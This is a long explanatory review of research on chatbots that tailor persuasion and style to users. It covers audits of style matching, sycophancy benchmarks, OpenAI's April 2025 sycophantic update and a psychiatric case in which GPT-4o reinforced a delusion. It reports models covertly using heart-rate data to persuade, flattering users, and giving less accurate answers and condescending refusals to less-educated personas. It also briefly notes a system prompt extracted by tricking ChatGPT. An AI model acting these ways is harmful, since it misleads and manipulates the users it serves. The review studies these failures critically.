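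This explanation fits the result from ChangeMyView, where replies with more new content words changed more minds. But the researchers randomised the instructions and models, not the number of claims, and a model that supplies more facts may also write more clearly or sound more expert. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between claims and persuasion was .76, with plausible values from .05 to .99.

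Participants who changed their minds because of accurate evidence were informed, even if a chatbot chose the evidence to suit its case. But nobody can check 25 claims in nine minutes, and the number of facts may impress people who don't weigh them individually. The models were also less accurate when they supplied more facts. In fact-checks, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people, because telling another model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

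### Adapting to a user's body

Personality and values change slowly, but a chatbot could also adapt to a person's reactions in the moment. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets each had four spoken debates with GPT-4 Turbo. In two of the debates, the headset sent data on the person's heart rate and pupil size to the model, which was instructed to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second debate.

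While the sensing was secret, participants rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Over all four debates, their opinions, also measured on a seven-point scale, moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot when it received the signals. Opinions moved towards it in 53% of debates with sensing and 26% of those without. After the researchers revealed the sensing, the gap in perceived persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points, but the effect on opinions did not clearly change. The debates after the disclosure always came last, so fatigue or familiarity could explain the lower ratings.

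These effects are large for any kind of tailoring, but their cause is unclear. The chatbot that received the signals also received the instructions about mood and tone, while the other received neither. A fairer test would give some participants a chatbot with the same instructions but another person's heartbeat data. If that chatbot persuaded them just as well, adapting to participants' own bodies would not explain the effects.

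The adaptive chatbot may have been more persuasive because it made more plain assertions rather than because it adapted to people's pulse. In the transcripts, about 68% of the replies with sensing contained a question mark, compared with 92% of those without. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, motivational interviews, which relied on questions and offered no new arguments, were often the least persuasive approach. The true effect on opinion could also be much smaller than the measured average, since the study had 24 participants and the confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 1.07 points.

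### How much of the effect is style

Style can affect a decision even when it isn't tailored to the reader. *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment* (Shin and Kim, 2023) tested 20 complaints that Americans had made about financial firms. ChatGPT edited each one to be clearer, more coherent or more professional while keeping its content. 210 people then rated how likely they would be to pay compensation if they were handling the complaint. The average rating was 3.52 out of 7 for the edited versions and 2.78 for the originals.

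In a second experiment, 400 people who had worked in finance judged complaints by either their clarity or their professionalism. Complaints that ChatGPT had edited for professionalism still did better than the originals with readers judging clarity, and those edited for clarity did better with readers judging professionalism. Shin and Kim call this linguistic feature alignment, because an edit improves many features at once and is likely to include the one a reader values. But if the edit helps with every reader, there is no need to match it to any of them. A simpler explanation is that people respond to good writing, partly because they can see what the complaint is about. The decisions were hypothetical. A more professional complaint may also sound more certain even when its facts are the same.

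The experiments support only an upper limit on the effect of fitting style to a particular person. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval extending to about 0.64. The 0.43 points are less than a twentieth of their chatbots' average effect, and they include the effect of any changes personalisation made to the arguments. If those changes helped at all, the changes in style contributed less than 0.43 points. Argyle and colleagues also tested a new presentation of the same core arguments and detected no advantage.

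The larger effects that Xu, Zhou and Zhao attribute to style concern which of two adverts people prefer, and can't be converted into percentage points of opinion change. On political questions, then, the style of a tailored message probably accounts for a fraction of a percentage point, and possibly nothing. This estimate covers only style that changes as a by-product of tailoring. The researchers gave the personalised models participants' opinions and reasons, but did not try to make the models write like the participants. A model that did so deliberately might have a larger effect or put people off.

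## Audits of whether models match users and whether their answers change

Most of the chatbots in the experiments so far were instructed to copy someone or to suit a personality. People who ask an ordinary assistant about a tax or a rash give no such instructions, so style matching can affect them only if the assistant does it unprompted. What an assistant says might also change with how the user writes, even if its style stays the same. Auditors can check for both without recruiting participants, by sending models controlled inputs or collecting existing conversations and comparing the replies.

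### Matching without instructions

*Do language models accommodate their users?*, by Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, tested whether a model matches the other speaker more than a person would. The conversations came from radio interviews, film scripts and everyday dialogues written by learners of English. A model read at least the first five turns of a conversation and then wrote one speaker's lines. The researchers compared each line with the other speaker's previous turn, and did the same for the person's original line and for a line picked at random from the collection. The random line indicates how alike two texts look when nobody is adapting.

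The researchers tested four sizes each of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, before and after training as assistants, on all three collections, for 48 tests in total. In 38 tests, the model reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the person had, and in 30 its reply was closer in length to the previous turn than the person's was. Models matched function words more than people did less often, in 10% to 56% of tests depending on the category of word.

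Some of this excess matching is accidental. The largest pretrained Llama model used fewer quantifiers than people did, whether or not the previous turn contained one. It still seemed to match people's quantifiers unusually well because most turns in that collection have none, so a model that rarely uses them will usually match. The human baseline was also low. The film characters matched each other more closely than random lines did in only one of nine function-word categories, perhaps because a screenwriter wrote both parts.

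The models were also continuing a script rather than answering a user. On most measures, a model's first line resembled the earlier lines of the speaker it had replaced more than the other speaker's. In some categories of function words, the assistant versions of Gemma matched less than people did. In 47% of its lines, the largest of them used more conjunctions than the person had, which suggests a fixed habit. But the assistant versions repeated names more often than people did.

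Real chats show little sign that models gradually match their users' style. Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, calculated language style matching (LSM) scores for more than 52,000 English conversations between users and chatbots, drawn from two collections. In one collection, the models' average scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.72. In the other, chatbots based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both averaged about 0.68. Conversations between people usually score between 0.83 and 0.94.

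That comparison puts the chatbots at a disadvantage. Many users want an essay or a list, and a person who wrote one for them would probably score low too. Short messages also lower the scores, and the researchers included messages as short as 20 words. The trend within conversations is better evidence, because it compares each conversation with itself. Matching fell slightly between the first exchange and the second, then stayed level. Larger models didn't match better than smaller ones.

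Scores rose only modestly even when researchers deliberately tried to raise them. When Durandard and colleagues explained the LSM formula to Llama 3 8B and told it to score as high as it could, its average rose from 0.64 to 0.67. Adjusting the model's word probabilities as it wrote raised the average to 0.71. McMahon's debating agent also fell well short of its target score.

Models seem to adopt their conversation partner's grammar. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, had GPT-4o talk to itself in 17 assigned styles, always about what makes a good day. They took the grammatical constructions in the second half of each conversation and checked whether the other speaker had used them in the first half. For constructions of average frequency, the odds that the other speaker had used them were about 22% higher than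 the odds for a speaker from an unrelated conversation. In 650 recorded phone calls between people, the figure was about 26%.

The comparison with unrelated conversations is a good control, because two agents that had only drifted back to GPT-4o's usual grammar would have come to resemble every other agent too. The researchers also followed one pair of agents through 506 conversations and found that their grammar grew steadily more alike, but this evidence is weaker because drift could explain it. The study involved no users, and few readers would notice such a small change in how often a construction appears.

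Chang and Wang, in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, studied real users with PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and various models. They calculated matching scores for 112 categories of words, including function words and words about emotion and time. In 98 categories, the trend over the conversation differed significantly from the average trend, and in 58 of those it was above the average. This count can't show that models and users converge, as Chang and Wang conclude, because some categories will always be above an average and others below it, even if matching is falling overall.

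Their test of who follows whom is more informative. It measures whether one party's past use of a category helps to predict the other's next use. *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures* (2025), a shorter report of the work, found that models followed users more often than users followed models. Models adapted in 72% of cases for users from the most individualist countries and 64% for those from the least. In a separate comparison of countries by how readily they accept hierarchy, users adapted in 25% to 31% of cases. However, the test can't separate style matching from staying on topic, because a reply to a question about feelings or deadlines will use words about feelings or deadlines.

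Users and models were also more alike in their use of words such as "must" and "have to" when the users came from countries that readily accept hierarchy. This was the only significant effect of national culture on matching, and it too could reflect what people chose to talk about.

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave models unequal roles, such as school principal and teacher, and had them talk to each other. If pronouns made up 1% of the words when principals talked among themselves and 4% when teachers did, a principal talking to a teacher would count as coordinating when her rate was closer to 4% than to 1%. Across eight word categories, including pronouns, agents based on four openly available models coordinated on six or seven on average. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 coordinated on about four, the number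 expected by chance if an agent were equally likely to be closer to either rate.

Agents in junior roles coordinated slightly more than those in senior ones, but the difference wasn't significant. By contrast, lawyers appeared to match Supreme Court justices more than the justices matched them. Vijjini and colleagues suggest that GPT models coordinate less because their training favours concise, neutral conversation. That would fit the other audits, in which assistants have a strong style of their own and adjust it only slightly towards the other speaker's. However, most of these models are at least one generation old, and products that remember a user may behave differently.

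### Users who pick up the model's style

Users could also move towards the assistant's style. If they adopted its terms for a disputed subject, they might adopt some of the framing too. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), 312 Americans had up to eight minutes to find an embassy on a map with help from NAVI, a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Half talked to a friendly, encouraging version and half to a blunt one. The friendly version wrote longer messages and used more positive words than the blunt one, but its users did not write longer or more positive messages than the blunt version's users. A separate measure of writing style also showed no sign that users had moved towards the style of the version they talked to.

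Users whose chatbot used more numbers tended to use more numbers themselves (a correlation of 0.39), and the same was true of personal pronouns (0.31) and words about work (0.43). The shared task probably explains much of this, since a user and a chatbot counting streets together will both use numbers. The correlations also don't show who followed whom. Users spent only a few minutes asking for directions, which is a weak test of whether people who talk to an assistant every day come to write like it.

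NAVI's manner may still have affected what people did. About 76% of the friendly version's users found the embassy, compared with 62% of the blunt version's. Both versions described the same route, but the friendly one also repeated instructions to people who seemed confused and sometimes added tips about landmarks, which may explain why its users did better.

### When the same question gets a different answer

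An assistant that keeps its own style can still give different users different answers to factual questions. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put different short user biographies before the same multiple-choice questions. One described a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate. Another described Jimmy, from a small Texas town, who "didn't get much schoolin'". A third described Alexei, from a Russian village, who wrote in broken English. The questions came from science exams and from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

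Claude Opus answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly when given no user biography. In a comparison of men and women from three countries, its accuracy fell to about 92% for Americans with little education and about 80% for Iranians with little education. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 96% to between 93% and 94%, wherever the users came from.

Those biographies both described the user's background and imitated how such a person might write, so either the background or the style could have caused the drop. A further comparison used pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language that differed only in education. Claude scored 94.8% on the science questions for the educated Iranian and 69.3% for the less educated one. Stated education was therefore enough to lower Claude's accuracy, without any real difference in style. GPT-4 showed no significant effect. Llama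 3 did worse with all four of these biographies, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, so adding any biography may lower a small model's accuracy.

Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers judged almost 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. With no biography, Claude correctly said that nuclear bombs release a much larger share of their energy as heat than conventional bombs do. When the same question came with Alexei's biography attached, Claude declined to answer and suggested talking about fishing or folk music.

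Some replies imitated the user's style and still gave the correct answer. Claude correctly told Alexei that "Bar graph is right answer", in a style that resembles elderspeak. But the invented biographies were caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and people seldom introduce themselves to an assistant this way. The models are also from 2024, so these results don't establish that current ones treat users like this.

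*Lost in the Request* (2026) tests style more directly by rewording the request itself. Its AI agents answered questions about a collection of emails (EnronQA) or carried out tasks (ToolTalk and WorkBench). The table gives the change in success rate from the original wording, in percentage points.

| Rewording | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
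| Formal | −1.0, not significant | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Casual | −1.0, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

Formal users got worse answers than casual ones, the opposite of what a prejudice against uneducated writing would produce. Perhaps formal requests, like indirect ones, obscure the instruction with polite wording. All four dialects of English tested also lowered accuracy on the email questions, by between 2.6 points for Singapore English and 3.9 for Indian English.

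Auditors need to know how often any rewording changes a model's answer before they attribute a change to dialect. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measured this with paraphrases. When Qwen-3 8B answered the same TruthfulQA question twice, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time with identical wording and 17.2% of the time with different wordings. Rewording had more effect than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations tested. Some of the reversals that *Framing the Narrative* found when it swapped politically loaded terms could come from this instability, but instability alone shouldn't consistently favour the user's side.

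A dialect speaker may also get a poor answer because the model can't interpret the dialect, rather than because it underestimates people who speak that way. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026), models correctly defined an average of 4.24% of words from the dialect of Mainz, Germany, compared with 86.89% of English words. The speaker is misinformed in either case, but the remedies differ. A model that can't interpret the dialect needs more examples of it, whereas a model that underestimates its speakers needs to stop drawing conclusions from how they write.

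Sometimes the answer should change with the user's dialect. *DialectLLM* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a shopping agent for red pants in a medium. An American wants trousers and a Briton wants underwear, so an agent that ignores dialect will get one of the orders wrong. An assistant can likewise infer from spelling which country's tax law a user probably means. The audits that matter most for belief therefore use questions whose correct answer is the same for everyone, such as those in the science exams or the factual questions that Kearney and colleagues added to real conversations.

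### Accepting the user's premise

A model can get every fact right and still fail to challenge a dubious premise. Cheng and colleagues built *ELEPHANT* (2025), a set of tests for social sycophancy, which they define as protecting a user's desired self-image too much. They compared eight models with people on requests for advice. The models accepted the user's framing in 90% of responses and offered emotional validation in 76%.

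Accepting a framing isn't always sycophantic. Someone who asks how to apologise to her sister has probably described the quarrel well enough, and challenging her account would be tiresome. The benchmark therefore also includes harder cases. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,777 statements that rest on assumptions and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In another 1,591 cases, the model is given the same conflict from each side, and it counts as sycophantic if it tells both parties that they did nothing wrong. Another model, GPT-4o, judges whether each open-ended reply accepts or challenges the premise.

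Yang and colleagues ran these tests on three small open models at each stage of training. They also used an older test in which a user describes her background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. The table gives the percentage of replies that agreed with the user on the older test, followed by an average of several *ELEPHANT* measures, including whether the model accepts the user's framing.

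| Model and test | After pretraining | After learning from sample replies | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, opinions | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3, opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3, opinions | 72.1 | 84.8 | 93.5 |
| SmolLM3, *ELEPHANT* | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3, *ELEPHANT* | 52.9 | 83.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3, *ELEPHANT* | 47.5 | 74.5 | 74.0 |

Most of the social sycophancy in these models was already present once they had learned from sample replies, although researchers usually blame sycophancy on training with human ratings. The developers who chose those samples may therefore bear more responsibility than the raters. Agreement with opinions is a partial exception, since later stages raised it by 14 points in OLMo 3 and 9 in Tülu 3. Most of OLMo 3's increase came after preference training, in a final round that rewards answers a computer can check. By contrast,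 the closely related OLMo 2 had almost stopped copying casual wording by the end of preference training.

In the opinion tests, users state their views outright, so the results don't show that a model infers opinions from style. The results also come from models run directly, not through an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared chat apps with the programming interfaces that auditors generally use and reported that sycophancy differed between them, so an audit of one may not apply to the other.

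### Persuasion nobody asked for

An assistant might also argue for something when the user only wanted information. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations began with questions from Reddit about marketing, politics and mental health, along with requests for simple explanations. Another model played the user in one of 15 ways, such as venting, arguing or telling an anecdote. The researchers told the assistant to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it minimal instructions in others.

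Models that were not instructed to persuade used at least one of 40 persuasion techniques in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. They used logical appeals in 68.9% of replies and framing in 34.3%. On the same questions, 63.4% of popular Reddit comments used at least one technique. People were more likely than the models to use negative emotion or personal testimony.

The list counts nearly anything that might help to convince someone, so the figure for the models is less alarming than it sounds. A reply that gives a reason for its advice contains a logical appeal, so most good advice would count. Long replies also have more room for a technique than short comments. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that finding a technique in a message doesn't mean the message persuades.

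In the comparison between users, which is more relevant to matching, the mix of techniques was much the same however the simulated user responded, though models paid more compliments to users who told anecdotes and gave more evidence to those who asked factual questions. The mix varied more by subject, with encouragement appearing in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. But the 15 ways of responding differ mainly in what the user is doing, such as correcting the assistant or asking for advice, so the audit provides little evidence about how models treat formal and casual users.

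Instructions to persuade produced a clearer change. Framing became 18.4 points more common, while replies that prompted users to think a question over fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7%. Default replies thus left users more room to reach their own conclusions than deliberately persuasive ones did. Experiments in which researchers tell a chatbot to win an argument may therefore be a poor guide to everyday chats.

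### From a changed answer to a changed belief

These audits can't show that anyone's beliefs changed, because they used biographies, old transcripts or other models in place of live users. A different answer changes a user's belief only if the user reads it, accepts it and would have believed something else after reading the original answer. If Claude refused to answer a real villager's question about bombs, the villager might look the answer up or already know it. Someone who got a wrong answer about a drug might believe it completely, because they would have no reason to suspect that a user with a different background got the right one.

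An audit can also miss influence. If two users get the same facts in different tones, the audit will record no change in substance, although one user may trust the reply more than the other does.

Combining audits with experiments gives a rough estimate of how far apart reversed answers could move users' opinions. In *Framing the Narrative*, 4.2% of pairs were reversed for commercial models and 16.9% for open ones. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots moved opinions by 9.4 points. If a reversed answer had that effect in each direction, the two users in a reversed pair would end up nearly 19 points further apart. Averaged over all pairs, that is about 0.8 points for commercial models and 3.2 for open ones.

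Those averages are probably too high, since the chatbots in the trials were instructed to persuade and most ordinary replies don't argue a case for nine minutes. They also include every reversal, though some may come from the instability that any rewording causes rather than from the user's terms. The effect would also be very uneven. With a commercial model, both users in about 96% of pairs would hear the case for the same side whichever terms they used, while those in the remaining pairs would hear opposite sides.

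## What deployed assistants have done and what developers promise

Developers can see how an assistant behaves with real users, not just the invented ones auditors use in tests. In April 2025 OpenAI had to explain publicly why ChatGPT, then used by 500 million people a week, had started flattering its users. The model's instructions at the time included matching the user's way of speaking, so style matching seemed to have turned into agreement, but OpenAI later gave a different explanation.

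### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

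*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the system prompts from before and after the change, which someone had tricked ChatGPT into revealing. The old prompt included "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new one dropped that sentence and included instructions to be warm but honest and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

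Willison also reprinted a reply posted on Reddit in which ChatGPT, in the voice of an excited friend, called a user's plan to sell excrement on a stick "absolutely brilliant". He at first blamed the instruction to match the user's vibe. He later corrected this, reporting that OpenAI had confirmed the instruction was not the cause and that other people had noticed it in the prompt long before the update. An instruction that was already there can't explain a sudden change by itself, although it could have made the updated model's flattery worse.

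OpenAI attributed the fault to training, in which several reward signals score the model's replies. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably increased it further because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Memory of earlier chats also increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

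The thumbs-up signal could have changed the model's style and its agreement at the same time. If users reward both a friendly tone and praise for their ideas, a model trained on their ratings will learn both, even if neither leads to the other. The emergency fix also changed both at once, removing the instruction to match users and adding one against flattery. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by testing the old and new models with and without the matching instruction, but its published accounts include no such comparison.

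OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because of this overlap. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but its pre-launch checks did not yet include their work. The company released the model because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Their reaction fits Eder and colleagues' finding that people trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them.

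### Echoed values in conversation logs

The ChatGPT episode involved a faulty update, so it doesn't show how much an assistant echoes its users in ordinary use. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgment rather than facts alone. Most were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To protect users' privacy, Claude models analyzed the conversations and no person read them. The models labelled the values expressed by the user and by Claude, such as "authenticity" or "clarity", and classified how Claude had responded to the user's values.

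Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of these conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. The researchers counted a value as mirrored when the same label appeared for both the user and Claude. Among conversations in which the user had expressed a value, mirroring occurred in 20.1% of the supportive ones, 15.3% of those in which Claude reframed the user's concern, and 1.2% of those in which it strongly resisted.

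Much of this mirroring is probably harmless. Users expressed "authenticity" more than any other value, most often when they wanted marketing copy, fiction or help with their careers. If a user asks for an advert that sounds authentic and Claude writes one, the exchange counts as mirroring, though nobody's beliefs are at stake. Some matches also happen by chance. Claude expressed "clarity" in 16.6% of conversations, so about one in six users who mentioned clarity would have got a match even if what they said had no effect on Claude's values. A separate analysis did adjust for how common each value is, and found that Claude was disproportionately likely to repeat certain values after a user raised them.

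The contrast between support and resistance is also weaker evidence than it looks. The labelling model was told to include values Claude endorsed in the user when listing Claude's own values, so supportive replies were bound to show more mirroring. But labels had to be identical to match, so "honesty" for the user and "transparency" for Claude would not count, and the true amount of mirroring may be higher. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Values in the wild*, acknowledges that some mirroring makes for a more empathetic partner and some is "pure sycophancy", and that the results don't distinguish between the two.

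Anthropic repeated the exercise in July 2026 with newer models and 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. *Claude’s values across models and languages* reports that Sonnet 4.6 stood out for mirroring the user's tone and formality and for affirming the user's ideas and work. Opus 4.7 stood out for pushing back on false assumptions and criticising users' work candidly. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, so the difference doesn't just reflect who used which model.

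These descriptions summarise thousands of conversations, so they don't show that Sonnet agreed more in the conversations where it matched the user's tone. The character training that made it warm may have produced both habits. The differences between models were also small. On a scale from warmth to rigour, Sonnet's average was 0.17 standard deviations towards warmth, far less than the usual variation between conversations.

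Claude's responses also varied with the user's language, leaning towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and towards rigour in English and Russian. In Anthropic's example, a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who asked Claude to assess the same business plan might form different views of its quality. That would be a change in substance resulting from the user's language, though the researchers didn't measure what users came to think. They left the effect of a user's tone and style within a single language for later work.

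Direct measurements of sycophancy vary considerably by subject. In a 2026 Anthropic study of people seeking personal guidance, which Willison quotes, an automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. On these two subjects, Claude usually has only the user's account, which makes it harder for Claude to disagree and for a classifier to determine when it should have.

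All these figures come from a developer that used its own model to evaluate its own product. In February 2026, Anthropic began a pilot that lets outside research groups write questions about a sample of conversations, such as whether the assistant ever pushes back. Claude still reads the conversations and answers the questions.

### A delusion in the user's own words

Agreement may do the most harm when the user's belief is a symptom of illness. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025), a psychiatric case report, describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind a digital version of himself for her to find. She had gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant. She pressed GPT-4o over a long night to "unlock" information about him and to use "magical realism energy".

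The chatbot warned her that it could not replace her brother and that nobody could download his consciousness, but it also told her that tools for digital resurrection were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it assured her that she wasn't crazy and that a door was waiting for her to knock in the right rhythm, an image that resembled her own talk of unlocking. She was in a psychiatric hospital within hours. She recovered with treatment, but the delusions came back about three months later, after poor sleep and more conversations with the chatbot.

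A case report can establish that something happened at least once. This one is better documented than most because the patient's doctors could read her chat logs instead of relying on her memory. In the logs, a widely used assistant warned her that what she wanted was impossible, but then elaborated on her delusional imagery and reassured her in the same conversation.

The report can't show that the chatbot made her ill. Lack of sleep and stimulants can each contribute to psychosis, she was grieving, and people who are becoming psychotic may seek out long conversations of this kind. The relapse doesn't identify the cause either, since poor sleep and chatbot use resumed together. One case also can't show how common such episodes are. Doctors write up striking cases, and a user whom a chatbot talks out of a delusion may never see a doctor.

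The effect of the vocabulary is even harder to isolate. The chatbot might have done just as much damage if it had told her in plain clinical English that her brother's digital self was probably out there. Using her imagery might even have done some good if the chatbot had gently told her that the door was closed. Therapists often use a patient's own words without endorsing the belief behind them.

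### What the written rules let vary

OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026, is mainly a set of ranked rules. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation.

OpenAI ranks its instructions by who can override them and how. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), tone and style are guidelines, which the model can set aside based on hints in the conversation. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing (OpenAI, 2025). Truthfulness and objectivity sit one level higher, and only an explicit instruction can change them because, OpenAI says, they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

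The October revision sharpened this division. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants the model to adapt its style to people's preferences. Users can still ask the model to argue from a particular point of view, but the model should not infer that they want this merely because it thinks they would like to hear it. For example, if a user writes like a campaigner against the estate tax, the model may answer in her tone but should not assume that she wants the case against the tax.

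| What might vary | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and format | Follow the user's preferences, including implied ones | Adapt to the setting |
| Persona | Users and developers can ask for one | Businesses can assign one, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks |
| Point of view | Objective, unless someone explicitly asks for a side | Balanced on contested political questions by default |
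| Facts | Truthful, unless someone explicitly asks for something else | No sincere falsehoods, including white lies |
| Hidden aims | No pursuit of revenue or unhelpful time on the site at the user's expense | No influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing |

The two documents differ less on facts than they appear to in the table. Anthropic's ban covers only sincere assertions, so Claude can write a one-sided essay or play a character if a user asks. In both cases the user knows she has asked for something other than a straight answer.

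Vocabulary is harder to classify than tone. If a user asks about the "death tax", repeating her term might count as following her style, which the Model Spec allows, or as taking a side, which it allows only on request. Anthropic addresses this more directly by telling Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones on contested political topics. Using both "estate tax" and "death tax" once might keep the reply from sounding like a correction.

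A rule against false statements is least useful for framing, because two slanted replies about the estate tax could both be entirely true. Anthropic's rules also count it as deception when Claude deliberately creates a false impression through selective framing, even if every statement is accurate. But a model isn't acting deliberately when it drifts into a frame because the user's wording made that frame likely, which is probably how most of the shifts in *Framing the Narrative* came about.

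The new Model Spec also has a section on using context such as past chats and stored memories. According to the summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should adjust to what it knows of the user without overgeneralising, and do so silently or naturally when possible. This avoids tiresome announcements of every remembered fact, but a user may not know that her history has shaped a reply.

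Mowshowitz objects to the revision for another reason. OpenAI described removing passages on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity as deleting style guidance, but he thinks these were never matters of style. Any rule that lets style vary and holds the rest fixed requires someone to decide which traits are style. That is difficult because warmth, for example, can affect both how a criticism sounds and whether the assistant makes it.

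Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI released its sycophantic April 2025 update when the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and *SpecEval* (2025) uses this gap to show why outsiders should test models against their developers' promises. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the current version, which Constantin (2026) also reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how far its models fall short. The company reports that newer models comply better, though a little of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after their release. Anthropic's constitution also rejects sycophancy, but Claude still showed it in a quarter of conversations about relationships.

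### Settings that users choose

Developers can avoid guessing what style a user wants by letting the user choose it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in April 2025, OpenAI argued that no single default personality could suit everyone and promised a choice of several. ChatGPT users could already write custom instructions, and by the end of that year they could also choose presets such as professional, candid and quirky, and adjust how warm ChatGPT was and how many emoji it used. Anthropic added formal, concise and explanatory style presets to Claude in November 2024. Users could also have Claude match their own style by uploading samples of their writing.

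A user who has chosen a style knows about it and can switch it off, so the style is much less likely to influence her without her knowledge. But a user who chooses a warmer tone could also get fewer corrections. In Anthropic's 2026 logs, conversations in which Claude expressed more warmth tended to show less of the accuracy and rigour at the other end of the scale. This is only a correlation, and people may bring different problems to warm conversations, so a warmth setting may not have the same effect.

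OpenAI's rule is that personalisation in its own products should never override any principle above the level of a guideline, so no personality should make ChatGPT less truthful. Developers who build other products on OpenAI's models don't have to follow that rule, although OpenAI encourages them to. A blunt preset doesn't protect users from sycophancy, since Sun and Wang found that people took a chatbot's agreement as more sincere when the chatbot didn't praise them.

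### The European ban on manipulative techniques

Developers can change their own rules at any time, but the European Union's AI Act is law. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, and the first item on its list concerns manipulation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

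A system breaks this part of the Act only if it meets all of these conditions. It must use subliminal techniques that people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must lead someone to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or others.

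Ordinary style matching might meet the first condition. People rarely notice when someone matches their articles and pronouns, so a regulator could argue that a system built to do this works below the level of consciousness. It would be much harder to argue that style matching meets the rest. A reply that states the estate tax rules accurately in a user's own casual style leaves her as able to make an informed decision as a formal reply would, and perhaps more so. The experiments on chatbots that copy their users have not found that matching changes opinions, let alone decisions.

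The Act's ban also depends on what people do. A user who becomes surer that Congress should abolish the estate tax has not yet made a decision, and if she votes differently as a result, a regulator would still have to identify a significant harm. The Act's preamble refers to serious effects on people's health or finances, including harm that builds up over time. Much belief steering therefore falls outside the ban, even if it is wrong.

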